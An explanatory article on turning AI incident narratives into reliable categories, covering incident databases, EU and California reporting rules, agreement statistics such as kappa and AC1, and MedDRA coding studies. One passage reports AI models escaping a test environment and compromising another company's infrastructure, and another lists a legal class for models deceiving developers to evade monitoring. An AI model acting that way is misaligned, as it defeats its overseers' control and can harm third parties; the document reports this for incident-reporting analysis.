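# Coding free-text AI incident reports into reliable categories

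## From a written account of an AI failure to a category

An incident narrative is a free-text account of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Journalists write most of the public ones, and complainants, lawyers and companies write others. Finding out how often AI systems fail in a particular way requires turning these accounts into countable data, usually by coding them. The coder, a person or a language model, assigns each narrative to one or more predefined categories. Researchers call the set of categories a taxonomy and the written rules for applying it a codebook.

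Two careful coders often put the same narrative in different categories. Medicine has worked on this problem for decades, because hospitals, drug companies and regulators also collect written accounts of harm and need to count them. People who study AI failures encountered it much more recently.

### One invented case, step by step

Here is an invented narrative, in the form a local newspaper might print it. Triage means sorting patients by urgency.

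> A 58-year-old man with chest pain used the hospital's triage chatbot on Monday. It advised him to book a routine appointment. He had a heart attack on Tuesday. Staff mentioned that the vendor had updated the tool that week.

Before this event can appear in a statistic, someone has to write it down, an editor has to enter it in a database, a coder has to assign it categories, and an analyst has to count the codes.

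Many events are never written up. A second patient who received the same advice, ignored it and went to the emergency department has no story to tell a newspaper. Automated monitoring does not catch all of these events either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

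The writer also chooses the facts. These four sentences leave out what the man typed, whether a nurse saw the conversation, and what the update changed. The update is included because a staff member mentioned it, and most readers will take it for the explanation. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) separates facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can recover. What the update changed is probably just unavailable, since the vendor should know. But nobody can recover whether the man would have had the heart attack even with good advice, because he didn't get good advice.

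Next, an editor decides whether the story qualifies as one incident, several or none. If three other patients got the same reply that week, the database could gain one entry or four. The editor also chooses a start date, which could be that of the update, Monday's chat or Tuesday's heart attack. Paeth and colleagues give a real and much larger example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal once or record each family separately. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process, and the harm has no clear end because many of the children went into foster care.

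Automated collection can also count one incident twice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that attaches news articles to an event for four days. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear later are likely to become a separate event. A follow-up story two weeks after the invented heart attack could therefore put the same patient in the data twice.

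The next step is to assign a code. Suppose the codebook has a field for the cause of the failure, with "faulty software change" and "unknown" among the options. One coder picks "faulty software change" because the update and the bad advice fell in the same week. Another picks "unknown" because she can't tell from the story whether the update came before Monday's chat. Neither has misread the text. Real coders have the same trouble. Paeth and colleagues report on a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its developers repeatedly refined the definitions, examples and procedures, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because the annotators read the text from different cultural and personal backgrounds.

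If 50 narratives about medical chatbots mention a recent update, but only 10 contain any evidence that the update caused the failure, a lenient coder would count 50 update failures and a strict one would count 10. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which standard the coder used.

### Who collects the accounts

Three public collections supply most of the material. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, whose human editors work mainly from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Each incident has at least one such report. Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026. Its developers warn that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that the reports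 vary in quality and detail.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost fully automated. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or neither. The OECD's methodology gives two different rates for incidents and hazards combined, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. These amount to about 3,650 and 11,000 entries a year, so comparisons of the monitor's volume with that of other collections need care. The OECD expects that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide.

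The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. It also indexes public reports, and members of the public can submit cases.

In all three, the writer was usually a reporter with readers in mind. A reporter has reason to include the patient's age and the family's anger. There is less reason to include the software version, which matters to coders but to few other readers.

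### Where the definitions part

The three collections define an incident differently, and they differ most on near misses. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. They define near harm as behaviour that would have caused harm if something else in the surroundings had not prevented it, and give the example of self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. They use a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet produced an event. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to it. AIAAIC's definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm".

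Three versions of the invented case show the effect.

| | The man has a heart attack | A nurse notices the bad advice and sends him to emergency care | A tester finds the fault before any patient uses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | incident | incident (near harm) | issue |
| OECD monitor | incident | hazard | hazard |
| AIAAIC Repository | incident, once public | probably an incident, once public | doubtful, as there was no sudden event |

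These collections define "incident" differently, so their incidents are not directly comparable even when all the coders agree. The AI Incident Database includes "alleged" harm, so an accusation in a newspaper is enough, whereas the OECD's wording requires that the system led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The OECD's models classify events from press coverage alone, so the difference is probably smaller in practice than the wording suggests. The OECD monitor labels each event by the majority of its articles. If the models class two of an event's three articles as hazards, the whole event is labelled a hazard, whatever its first label was.

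Sidhu and colleagues regard conflicting definitions as a worse problem than the variety of taxonomies. They argue that different taxonomies can answer different questions about one event, but a definition determines who must report to whom, so someone must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions. This seems right for law, but the variety of taxonomies does more harm when counting incidents, since nobody has applied any single taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database.

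### When the category has legal force

A wrong code distorts a statistic in a research database, but under two recent laws a wrong code can determine whether a regulator learns of the event.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report every "serious incident" to the authorities of the member state where it happened. The kind of harm sets the deadline, which runs from the moment the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

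- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment

The triage case closely resembles an example in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), where an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The Commission treats this as indirect causation, which satisfies the causal requirement. Its draft also counts life-threatening illness and hospitalisation as serious harm. On that reading, the provider has 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if the man dies.

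This changes if the chatbot is legally a medical device. For devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which the Commission limits to significant interference on a large scale. One man's heart attack would then fall under the separate EU rules on medical devices instead of Article 73. The four sentences don't establish whether the chatbot is a device. The version in which a nurse catches the error would not be reportable under Article 73 either, because a serious incident requires harm to have occurred.

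The duty does not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union published amendments that postpone the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by existing EU product law, or safety components of them. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So whether an update like the one in the invented story is a "significant" change may become a legal question too.

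Under the amendments, providers that only the Commission's AI Office supervises will also send their reports directly to that office, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These providers include companies whose system runs on their own general-purpose model. The final version of the Commission's guidance was due in August 2025 but had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in summer 2026.

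The companies behind the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

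California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. It has its own category, the "critical safety incident", with four classes, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
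- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The triage case fits none of the four classes. The fourth class requires no harm, so a Californian regulator can learn of an event that Article 73 would leave out.

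Changing the definition alone can greatly change which events count as safety incidents. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. The final version uses California's definition instead.

### The older parallel in medicine

Medicine's nearest equivalent to the AI incident is the adverse event, an unwanted medical occurrence in a patient, whether or not the treatment caused it. This definition is useful because a doctor can report a heart attack in a patient who had just started a new drug without first deciding whether the drug caused it. Most definitions of an AI incident require some judgement about cause, through words such as "implicated" or "leads to". After an adverse event is reported, coders translate the account into standard terms, usually from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities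 (MedDRA).

One large difference between medical and AI incident reports is who writes them. Patients, clinicians and companies write most medical reports, while public AI incident entries come mainly from the press. A regulator with questions can often go back to the doctor who filed a report, but the editor of an AI database seldom has anyone comparable to call. Still, a long newspaper investigation can contain more about an AI system than a hurried clinical note does about a drug. Once Article 73 applies, providers will write the reports it requires, and that part of the AI record should become more like the medical one.

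### Reliability and validity

Coding can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding of the same narrative gives the same result. Researchers often express it as kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Validity is the degree to which a code correctly describes the event.

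The triage narrative can be coded with perfect reliability and no validity. Suppose the codebook contains the rule "if the text mentions a recent update, code the cause as a faulty software change". Ten coders follow it and all agree. The vendor's records later show that the update changed only the colours of the login page, and that the chatbot had been giving the same advice about chest pain for months. All ten coders were wrong, and an eleventh following the same rule would have made the same mistake.

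Suppose instead that an investigation finds that the chatbot underrated chest pain and that the hospital had stopped having nurses check its advice. The codebook allows only one cause per narrative. After reading the findings, one coder records a system error and another records missing human oversight. Both codes are true of the event, but the coders disagree, so the hospital's annual total of system errors depends on who was working that day. Adding a second cause field would fix this disagreement. But when two codes contradict each other, at least one must be false, so low reliability is usually a sign of a validity problem too. High reliability does not show that the codes are valid, and only evidence from outside the narrative, such as the vendor's records, could have exposed the ten coders' mistake.

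## How well clinical coders agree, and how agreement is measured

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of reports that two coders code the same way. This measure is misleading when one category is rare. If only 5 of a hospital's 100 incident reports describe severe harm, two coders who mark every report "not severe" without reading any of them will agree on all 100.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

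kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. If both coders call 10% of reports severe, they would both say "severe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of reports and both say "not severe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%.

In the two cases below, the coders agree on 90 of 100 reports. The only difference is how common the severe label is.

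| | Severe label is rare | Severe label is common |
|---|---|---|
| Reports each coder calls severe | 10 | 50 |
| Reports both call severe | 5 | 45 |
| Reports only one calls severe | 10 | 10 |
| Reports neither calls severe | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the coders' disagreements to the number expected by chance. Where the severe label is rare, the coders had 10 disagreements, 56% of the 18 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.44. Where the label is common, they again had 10, but that is 20% of the 50 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.80.

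They also describe a simpler measure, positive agreement, which covers only the category of interest. It is twice the number of reports that both coders call severe, divided by the total number of times the two coders used the label. This gives 10 / 20 = 0.50 in the rare case and 90 / 100 = 0.90 in the common case. In the rare case, then, when one coder calls a report severe, the other does so only half the time. Machine-learning researchers call this formula the F1 score.

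The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much larger in practice. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners reviewed prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm. Pairs of them agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies a chance agreement of about 92%. Reviewers found harm in roughly 3.5% of all the records, so most of their agreement was that there was no harm. When the researchers compared the practitioners' judgements with their own, raw agreement fell to 69.0%, but kappa rose to 0.37 because chance agreement was much lower; it works out at about 51%.

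### Weighted kappa, AC1 and alpha

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That suits categories with no order, such as "medication" and "fall", but not a scale of harm, where a disagreement between "none" and "severe" is worse than one between "moderate" and "severe". Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two codes are. A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights.

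Suppose two coders rate 100 reports, each calling 40 "none", 20 "moderate" and 40 "severe", and they disagree on 20.

| | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 disagreements are one level apart | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| All 20 are "none" against "severe" | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Weighted kappa can distinguish between these two pairs of coders, unlike ordinary kappa. But its value depends heavily on the weights, so a weighted kappa published without them is hard to interpret.

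The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 for data in which one category dominates. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of reports that the coders put in one of them, so it never exceeds 0.5. As one category becomes rarer, this estimate falls towards 0, while kappa's rises towards 1. In the two cases of 100 reports above, AC1 is 0.88 where the severe label is rare and 0.80 where it is common, which reverses kappa's ranking. A version called AC2 adds weights for ordered scales.

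Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that using AC1 might always be appropriate, because kappa can be very low when raw agreement is high. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The paper's evidence comes from three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials. When they judged whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, raw agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

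Their published counts can also support the opposite conclusion. The three evaluators labelled 4, 0 and 6 trials as "community". If the 84% is the share of trials on which all three agreed, which fits the other figures, then they split on nine trials, and only one of those got the "community" label from two people. The evaluators rarely agreed on which trials were community trials, and the kappa of 0.04 reflects that. AC1 is a fair summary of agreement on the average trial, but it greatly overstates agreement on the rare ones, which are usually what people who code incidents want to count. Positive agreement, or the table of counts, serves them better than either coefficient.

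Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Chance disagreement is calculated from the coders' pooled labels, with a small correction for sample size. Alpha works with any number of coders, with missing codes, and with ordered or unordered categories, so it is useful when a changing team codes a large collection. In the two cases of 100 reports, alpha is 0.45 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa.

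Alpha and kappa diverge when one coder is much more lenient than the other. In the earlier example of 50 chatbot narratives that mention a software update, a lenient coder would blame the update in all 50 and a strict coder in only 10, so they agree on 10. Kappa is exactly 0, because that is the agreement expected by chance given how often each coder blames the update. Alpha is −0.65, because it is calculated as if both coders should use the labels at the same rate, so the difference between their rates lowers the score. If the aim is a total that doesn't depend on who did the coding, alpha's assumption is more suitable.

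### The verbal bands

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual scheme comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

- 0 or below: poor
- up to 0.20: slight
- 0.21 to 0.40: fair
- 0.41 to 0.60: moderate
- 0.61 to 0.80: substantial
- 0.81 to 1.00: almost perfect

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary, though they still recommended them as a useful guideline. Other authors use different cutoffs. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as discordance, and cite a different 1977 article by Landis and Koch for this simpler rule.

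Vanbelle and colleagues advise against the bands, which they consider subjective. They also point out that Landis and Koch made the bands for one particular coefficient, and object that the bands ignore confidence intervals. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 guide, warns specifically against applying them to AC1. In the rare-label case, for example, the bands would rate agreement on the same 100 pairs of codes as "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

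The objection about confidence intervals matters just as much. With 100 reports, the kappa of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73, which overlaps four of the six bands, from slight to substantial. The kappa of 0.80 has a much narrower interval, about 0.68 to 0.92, with the same sample size. A rare category needs more double-coded reports before anyone can judge how well coders agree on it.

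### The five levels of MedDRA

Coders of adverse events choose from a far longer list than "severe" and "not severe". Version 26.1 of MedDRA has a hierarchy of five levels, with more than 78,000 terms at the lowest. The heart attack in the invented triage story can illustrate this hierarchy.

| Level | Term for the heart attack |
|---|---|
| System organ class | Cardiac disorders |
| High-level group term | Coronary artery disorders |
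| High-level term | Ischaemic coronary artery disorders |
| Preferred term | Myocardial infarction |
| Lowest-level term | Heart attack |

The coder picks a lowest-level term, which is close to the words people use in reports. Each lowest-level term belongs to a single preferred term, which names one medical concept. Analysts usually count events by preferred term. A preferred term can belong to more than one system organ class, with one marked as primary. For example, influenza's primary class is infections, but it also appears under respiratory disorders.

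Agreement therefore depends on the level at which it is measured. If one coder picks "itching" and another picks "pruritus", they disagree at the lowest level but agree at the next level up, because both terms belong to the preferred term "pruritus". Two coders who choose "abdominal pain upper" and "abdominal pain lower" disagree on the preferred term but agree on the high-level term.

### One early study of agreement

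Regulators and drug companies use the MedDRA dictionary worldwide, but there is surprisingly little research on whether coders using it agree. A 2012 systematic review by Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, found only one study of agreement between coders.

In *Experience using MedDRA for global events coding in HIV clinical trials* (Tonéatti, Saïdi and colleagues, 2006), two coders independently coded 260 events. According to Schroll and colleagues, the coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the events, and for about 5% their choices also differed at a higher level of the MedDRA hierarchy. Independent physicians found that 8% of the codes deviated from the original description.

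Agreement of 88% on preferred terms is better than the 90% in the rare-label case above. Two coders who choose at random among thousands of terms will almost never pick the same one, so unless a few terms dominate the data, chance agreement is near 0 and kappa would be only a little below 0.88. The coders also had favourable conditions, because Tonéatti and colleagues had set up a training programme, coding rules, guidelines for the doctors who wrote the reports, and a medical check of the results. The coders still had difficulties, mainly because of the doctors' imprecise wording and MedDRA's fine distinctions, according to the study.

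A larger study, *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues, 2018), examined how symptoms and side effects were coded on the website PatientsLikeMe. Members had described them in their own words, from "intercostal neuralgia" to "zombie mommy", and the site's staff had assigned MedDRA terms. An expert from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,234 of these terms and found 97% appropriate. That figure measures how often the expert accepted an existing term, not how often two coders independently chose the same one, so it doesn't show that agreement was better than in the smaller study.

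The FDA expert could see the existing code and judged whether it was acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass than having two people independently choose the same code. For one patient's "drop foot from surgery", the expert accepted the site's term but noted that a more specific one, for nerve damage after an operation, would have been preferable. Two independent coders could well have chosen different terms for that entry, which a study like that of Tonéatti and colleagues would have recorded as a disagreement. The analysis also left out 95 entries that the expert couldn't assess because the site's staff had relied on private messages with the patient. One of these patients had written "shocked by electricity house" and, when asked, explained that this meant seizures.

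### The Norwegian study of ambiguous reports

The most detailed evidence on how coders disagree comes from *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited all 33 people who code side-effect reports in Norway's public sector to take a survey, and 26 did. Most of the 26 were pharmacists, and 12 had used MedDRA for more than five years.

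The survey used 11 short descriptions from real reports in the Norwegian registry. One was an easy baseline, and the researchers found the rest by searching the registry for wording they knew caused trouble. Participants typed in their own terms instead of choosing from a list, and rated each task from 1 (easy) to 4 (very difficult). The researchers converted the answers to preferred terms and compared them with a standard they had agreed among themselves and with a MedDRA trainer. They dropped a twelfth description, which included a spot on the forehead resembling skin cancer, because they couldn't agree on a standard for it.

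The 26 participants gave 286 answers, and 103 (36%) matched the standard exactly. Another 16 contained every standard term plus at least one extra. Results varied greatly between tasks.

| Description (shortened) | Terms in the standard | Answers with all of them, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Itching on palms, soles and chest (baseline) | 1 | 26 |
| Kidney cancer that has spread | 1 | 25 |
| Serious low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia | 1 | 14 |
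| Raised liver enzymes and low platelets after a supplement | 4 | 13 |
| Contraceptive device that perforated the uterus | 3 | 10 |
| Developmental delay after epilepsy medicine in pregnancy | 4 | 10 |
| Swelling of the cheeks, eye area and hands | 3 | 9 |
| Fetal heart failure after the mother's acne medicine | 3 | 7 |
| Low mood, moodiness and tiredness | 5 | 3 |
| Brain haemorrhage after a fall, head injury uncertain | 4 | 2 |
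| Worsening of "low metabolism" | 3 | 0 |

Garmann and colleagues sorted the 183 answers that differed from the standard into three types. Substitutions, which replaced a standard term with another, were the most common. In 88 answers there was one replacement term, and the remaining figures imply that 26 more had at least two. Another 53 answers were omissions, which left out a standard term without replacing it. The other 16 were additions, which included the whole standard and something more.

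Over all the answers, participants replaced a standard term 152 times. The researchers checked how far up the hierarchy each replacement still differed from the original:

- 100 replacements (66%) fell under the same high-level term, such as "hypotension" for "procedural hypotension".
- 36 (24%) fell under a different high-level term but in the same system organ class.
- 16 (11%) landed in a different system organ class. One example is "thrombocytopenia", a diagnosis, for "platelet count decreased", a test result.

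An analyst who counts by high-level term would therefore avoid about two thirds of these substitutions, but would lose detail, since upper and lower abdominal pain share a high-level term but can point to very different conditions. Counting at a higher level also doesn't fix the 53 answers with plain omissions, because if a coder never records the head injury, it is missing at every level.

Counting agreement at a coarser level can also hide differences that the researchers did not score. On the kidney cancer task, 25 of 26 participants reached the standard preferred term, but only 16 picked a lowest-level term that recorded the cancer's spread.

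#### Felt difficulty was a poor guide

Participants rated the swelling task the easiest of all. Yet no more than three of them gave the same answer to it, the lowest agreement in the survey. They rated the task on low mood and tiredness as easy as the baseline, and only three included all five standard terms. (One sentence in the paper's results says that difficulty did match performance, but the data, the abstract and the list of key points all say otherwise, so a "not" has probably gone missing.)

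This differs from the earlier HIV study, in which errors were more common among events that the coders had rated as difficult, according to Garmann and colleagues' summary. That summary presents the 12% as a rate of inaccuracy rather than disagreement. Eleven tasks are too few to overturn the HIV study's finding, but relying on coders to flag hard cases is clearly risky. Many teams save money by having a second person code only the narratives that the first flags as hard, and under that practice the swelling report would probably never have reached a second coder.

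#### What the coders were thinking

Eight of the participants later discussed the tasks in small groups, and their explanations suggest that few of the differences came from carelessness.

The description "low metabolism" is a literal translation of *lavt stoffskifte*, the ordinary Norwegian expression for an underactive thyroid. The coders were fairly reliable on this task: 20 of the 26 chose "hypothyroidism", and none chose the answer key's "hypometabolism". The researchers concede that the coders were probably closer to what the reporter meant, but all 26 still counted as deviating from the key. Without this task, 103 of 260 answers (40%) would match the key.

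The writer of the brain haemorrhage report was "not sure" whether the patient had suffered a head injury. MedDRA's guidance is to code all the reported information and add none, so the standard included "head injury". Some coders thought uncertain information should stay uncoded. Others replied that everything in a side-effect report is uncertain and they would rather record too much than miss something. Both policies produce errors, so an organisation has to choose which kind it prefers.

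Some participants also let the suspected medicine influence the code. One would have considered coding the head injury if the medicine acted on the brain and could make people fall, but not if it was a blood thinner. Another insisted that the code should be the same whatever the medicine. MedDRA's training material separates coding from judging cause, but in Norway the same officers often do both. The coder who blamed the software update in the triage story would similarly have been reading the text with a theory of the cause already in mind.

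#### Why 36% is not an error rate

The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous descriptions and say that their results do not represent routine coding, so the 64% error rate does not show how often Norwegian coders get reports wrong in practice. The scoring was also strict, because an answer had to match the entire set of terms. A coder who gets each term right 90% of the time, independently, would match a five-term standard only 59% of the time.

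Participants also lacked the help they have in daily work, where they can ask a colleague, telephone the person who filed the report, see which medicine is suspected, and put details that fit no term into a free-text field. However, the researchers excluded every term that might have belonged in another field of the normal form, such as medical history, and they describe the remaining variation as a minimum. The study is good evidence of how coders diverge when a text is unclear, but nobody has established how often texts in the Norwegian registry are that unclear.

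### Agreement on patient-safety incidents

MedDRA terms mostly describe what happened to a patient's body. People who code AI incidents more often want to know what kind of failure occurred, what contributed to it and how serious the harm was. Patient-safety researchers code all three, so their agreement figures are the closer comparison. The narratives they used differ a good deal:

- Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, worked from Dutch patient records. Three reviewers independently read a random sample of 50 to test their agreement.
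- de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, combined staff reports, patient complaints and reviews of deaths at one Dutch hospital.
- Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, matched patients' complaints with staff reports of the same events at a London hospital.
- Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, used Australian investigation reports, which averaged more than 21 pages.
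- Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine short scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals.

| What the coders had to decide | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an incident occurred | Gaal and colleagues | kappa 0.58 |
| Type of incident | Bowditch and colleagues | kappa 0.95; 0.82 for subtypes |
| Type of incident | de Feijter and colleagues | kappa 0.73 |
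| Type of incident | Gaal and colleagues | kappa 0.64 |
| Type of problem, patients' accounts | Van Dael and colleagues | AC1 0.69 for three broad domains; 0.55 for finer categories |
| Type of problem, staff accounts | Van Dael and colleagues | AC1 0.78 for three broad domains |
| Underlying cause | Gaal and colleagues | kappa 0.74 |
| Severity of harm | Gaal and colleagues | kappa 0.63 |
| Severity of harm, patients' accounts | Van Dael and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.63 |
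| Severity of harm | Lee and colleagues | kappa 0.21 |

Coders agreed best on the type of incident, especially when they had practised together. The two Australian researchers first classified 20 reports jointly and then reached an agreement score of 0.95 on another 40. In both Australia and London, coders also agreed more on broad categories than on fine ones. The AC1 values from London can't be compared directly with the kappas, for the reasons given above, and they probably overstate agreement wherever a few categories dominated.

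The evidence that coders agree on causes is much weaker than a kappa of 0.74 suggests. Gaal and colleagues found 348 causes for 211 incidents, but they calculated kappa only from the first cause each reviewer listed. De Feijter and colleagues did the same with incident types, explaining that kappa assumes an item can belong to only one category. Two coders who agreed on every first cause but disagreed on all the others would still get a kappa of 1. The Norwegian study, which compared whole sets of terms, shows how much disagreement a measure based on first choices can miss.

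Bowditch and colleagues did not calculate a kappa for contributing factors. Each investigation report had a single coder, and the team settled unclear cases in weekly meetings, recording every new rule in a numbered version of the codebook. The team repeatedly had difficulty telling an organisation's policies from a ward's local practices. Meetings like these probably make coding more consistent, but without independent double coding nobody can say by how much. That is a serious gap for AI incidents, where the cause is often what people most want to count.

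Answers varied most on severity. Lee and colleagues asked nurses to place each scenario on a seven-level scale from near miss to an event that may have contributed to a death. Their published counts imply that two nurses picked at random would choose the same level about 36% of the time. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 the highest level. That scenario leaves the outcome open, so the nurses were probably imagining different consequences.

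Lee and colleagues blame the disagreement on insufficient training in harm assessment, which may be part of the reason, although nearly all the nurses had received some patient-safety training. Their statistic also made agreement look worse. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders that gives no credit for near agreement. They cite two earlier studies that used a US harm scale and found agreement of 0.45 and 0.48. Van Dael and colleagues used weighted kappa, which does give credit for near agreement, but their methods section doesn't state the weights. Their figure of 0.63 also excludes accounts with too little information about harm, which coders would have struggled to classify.

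Agreement on other judgements about harm varies just as widely. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, a 2012 review, found kappas from 0.23 to 0.95 for whether harm was preventable, and the averages differed by the definition each study used. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, a 2024 review, reports an average kappa of 0.67 and a range of 0.48 to 0.93 for coding injuries in hospital data, a more established task.

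### Is there a pass mark?

Some teams set a target in advance. McFadzean, Bilal and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of patient-reported safety concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic*, had a second person review a random 20% of their reports and aimed for a kappa above 0.7, a target they chose themselves. No regulator appears to have set a minimum kappa for coding safety reports, and none of the incident studies above cites one. Several instead use the verbal bands to describe their results.

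A single target is also easier to meet for some categories than for others. If each coder calls half of 100 reports severe, they can disagree on about 15 and still reach 0.7. If each calls a tenth of them severe, they can disagree on only about 5. Each pair of coders at the start of this section disagreed on 10 reports, but only one pair would reach 0.7.

A kappa target of 0.7 can also allow a lot of error in important counts. If two coders each call 10 of 100 reports severe, a kappa of 0.7 means that only about 7 reports are on both coders' lists. A team that wants to know whether severe incidents rose from 10 to 12 in a year would need much more evidence than a kappa that meets the target.

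## Category systems and coding rules

How well coders agree depends partly on the categories they can choose from. If the only options are "software fault" and "human error", coders will disagree about a report of a nurse who trusted a faulty chatbot, however carefully they read it.

### What makes a category codable

A taxonomy can allow one label per narrative or several. With one label, the totals add up to the number of incidents and kappa is easy to calculate, but a coder has to choose when a case fits two categories. Allowing several labels removes that choice, but a coder may stop at the first label that fits, and nobody will notice the omission. Coders can avoid both problems by answering a separate yes-or-no question about each category. This makes them consider every category and lets analysts calculate agreement for each, but it is slow, since 20 categories need 20 answers per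 narrative.

Coders also need a way to record that they can't tell, and the wording of this option matters. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which describes the older edition of CSET's harm taxonomy, reports that coders answered "unclear" for 44 of 100 incidents when asked whether harm had occurred or been narrowly avoided. When asked whether anyone had died, they answered "false" for 92, "true" for 8 and "unclear" for none, because under that question's definition, coders mark "false" if there is no evidence of a death. This default is reasonable for deaths, which reporters rarely leave out, but it would be a bad one for facts they often omit, such as whether a person was supervising the system.

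"Cannot tell" also needs to be separate from "other". The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository has a field for when a risk arises. The field's "Other" option covers both risks with no clear timing and risks that arise both before and after deployment. An analyst who sees "Other" can't tell whether the coder lacked information about timing or knew that the risk arises at both stages.

A codebook needs questions that filter out reports that don't belong in the data. The newer edition of CSET's taxonomy includes questions about whether an AI system was involved and whether the report is only about a test or study rather than an actual injury or loss. Without such questions, coders have to force these reports into a harm category or drop them using their own rules.

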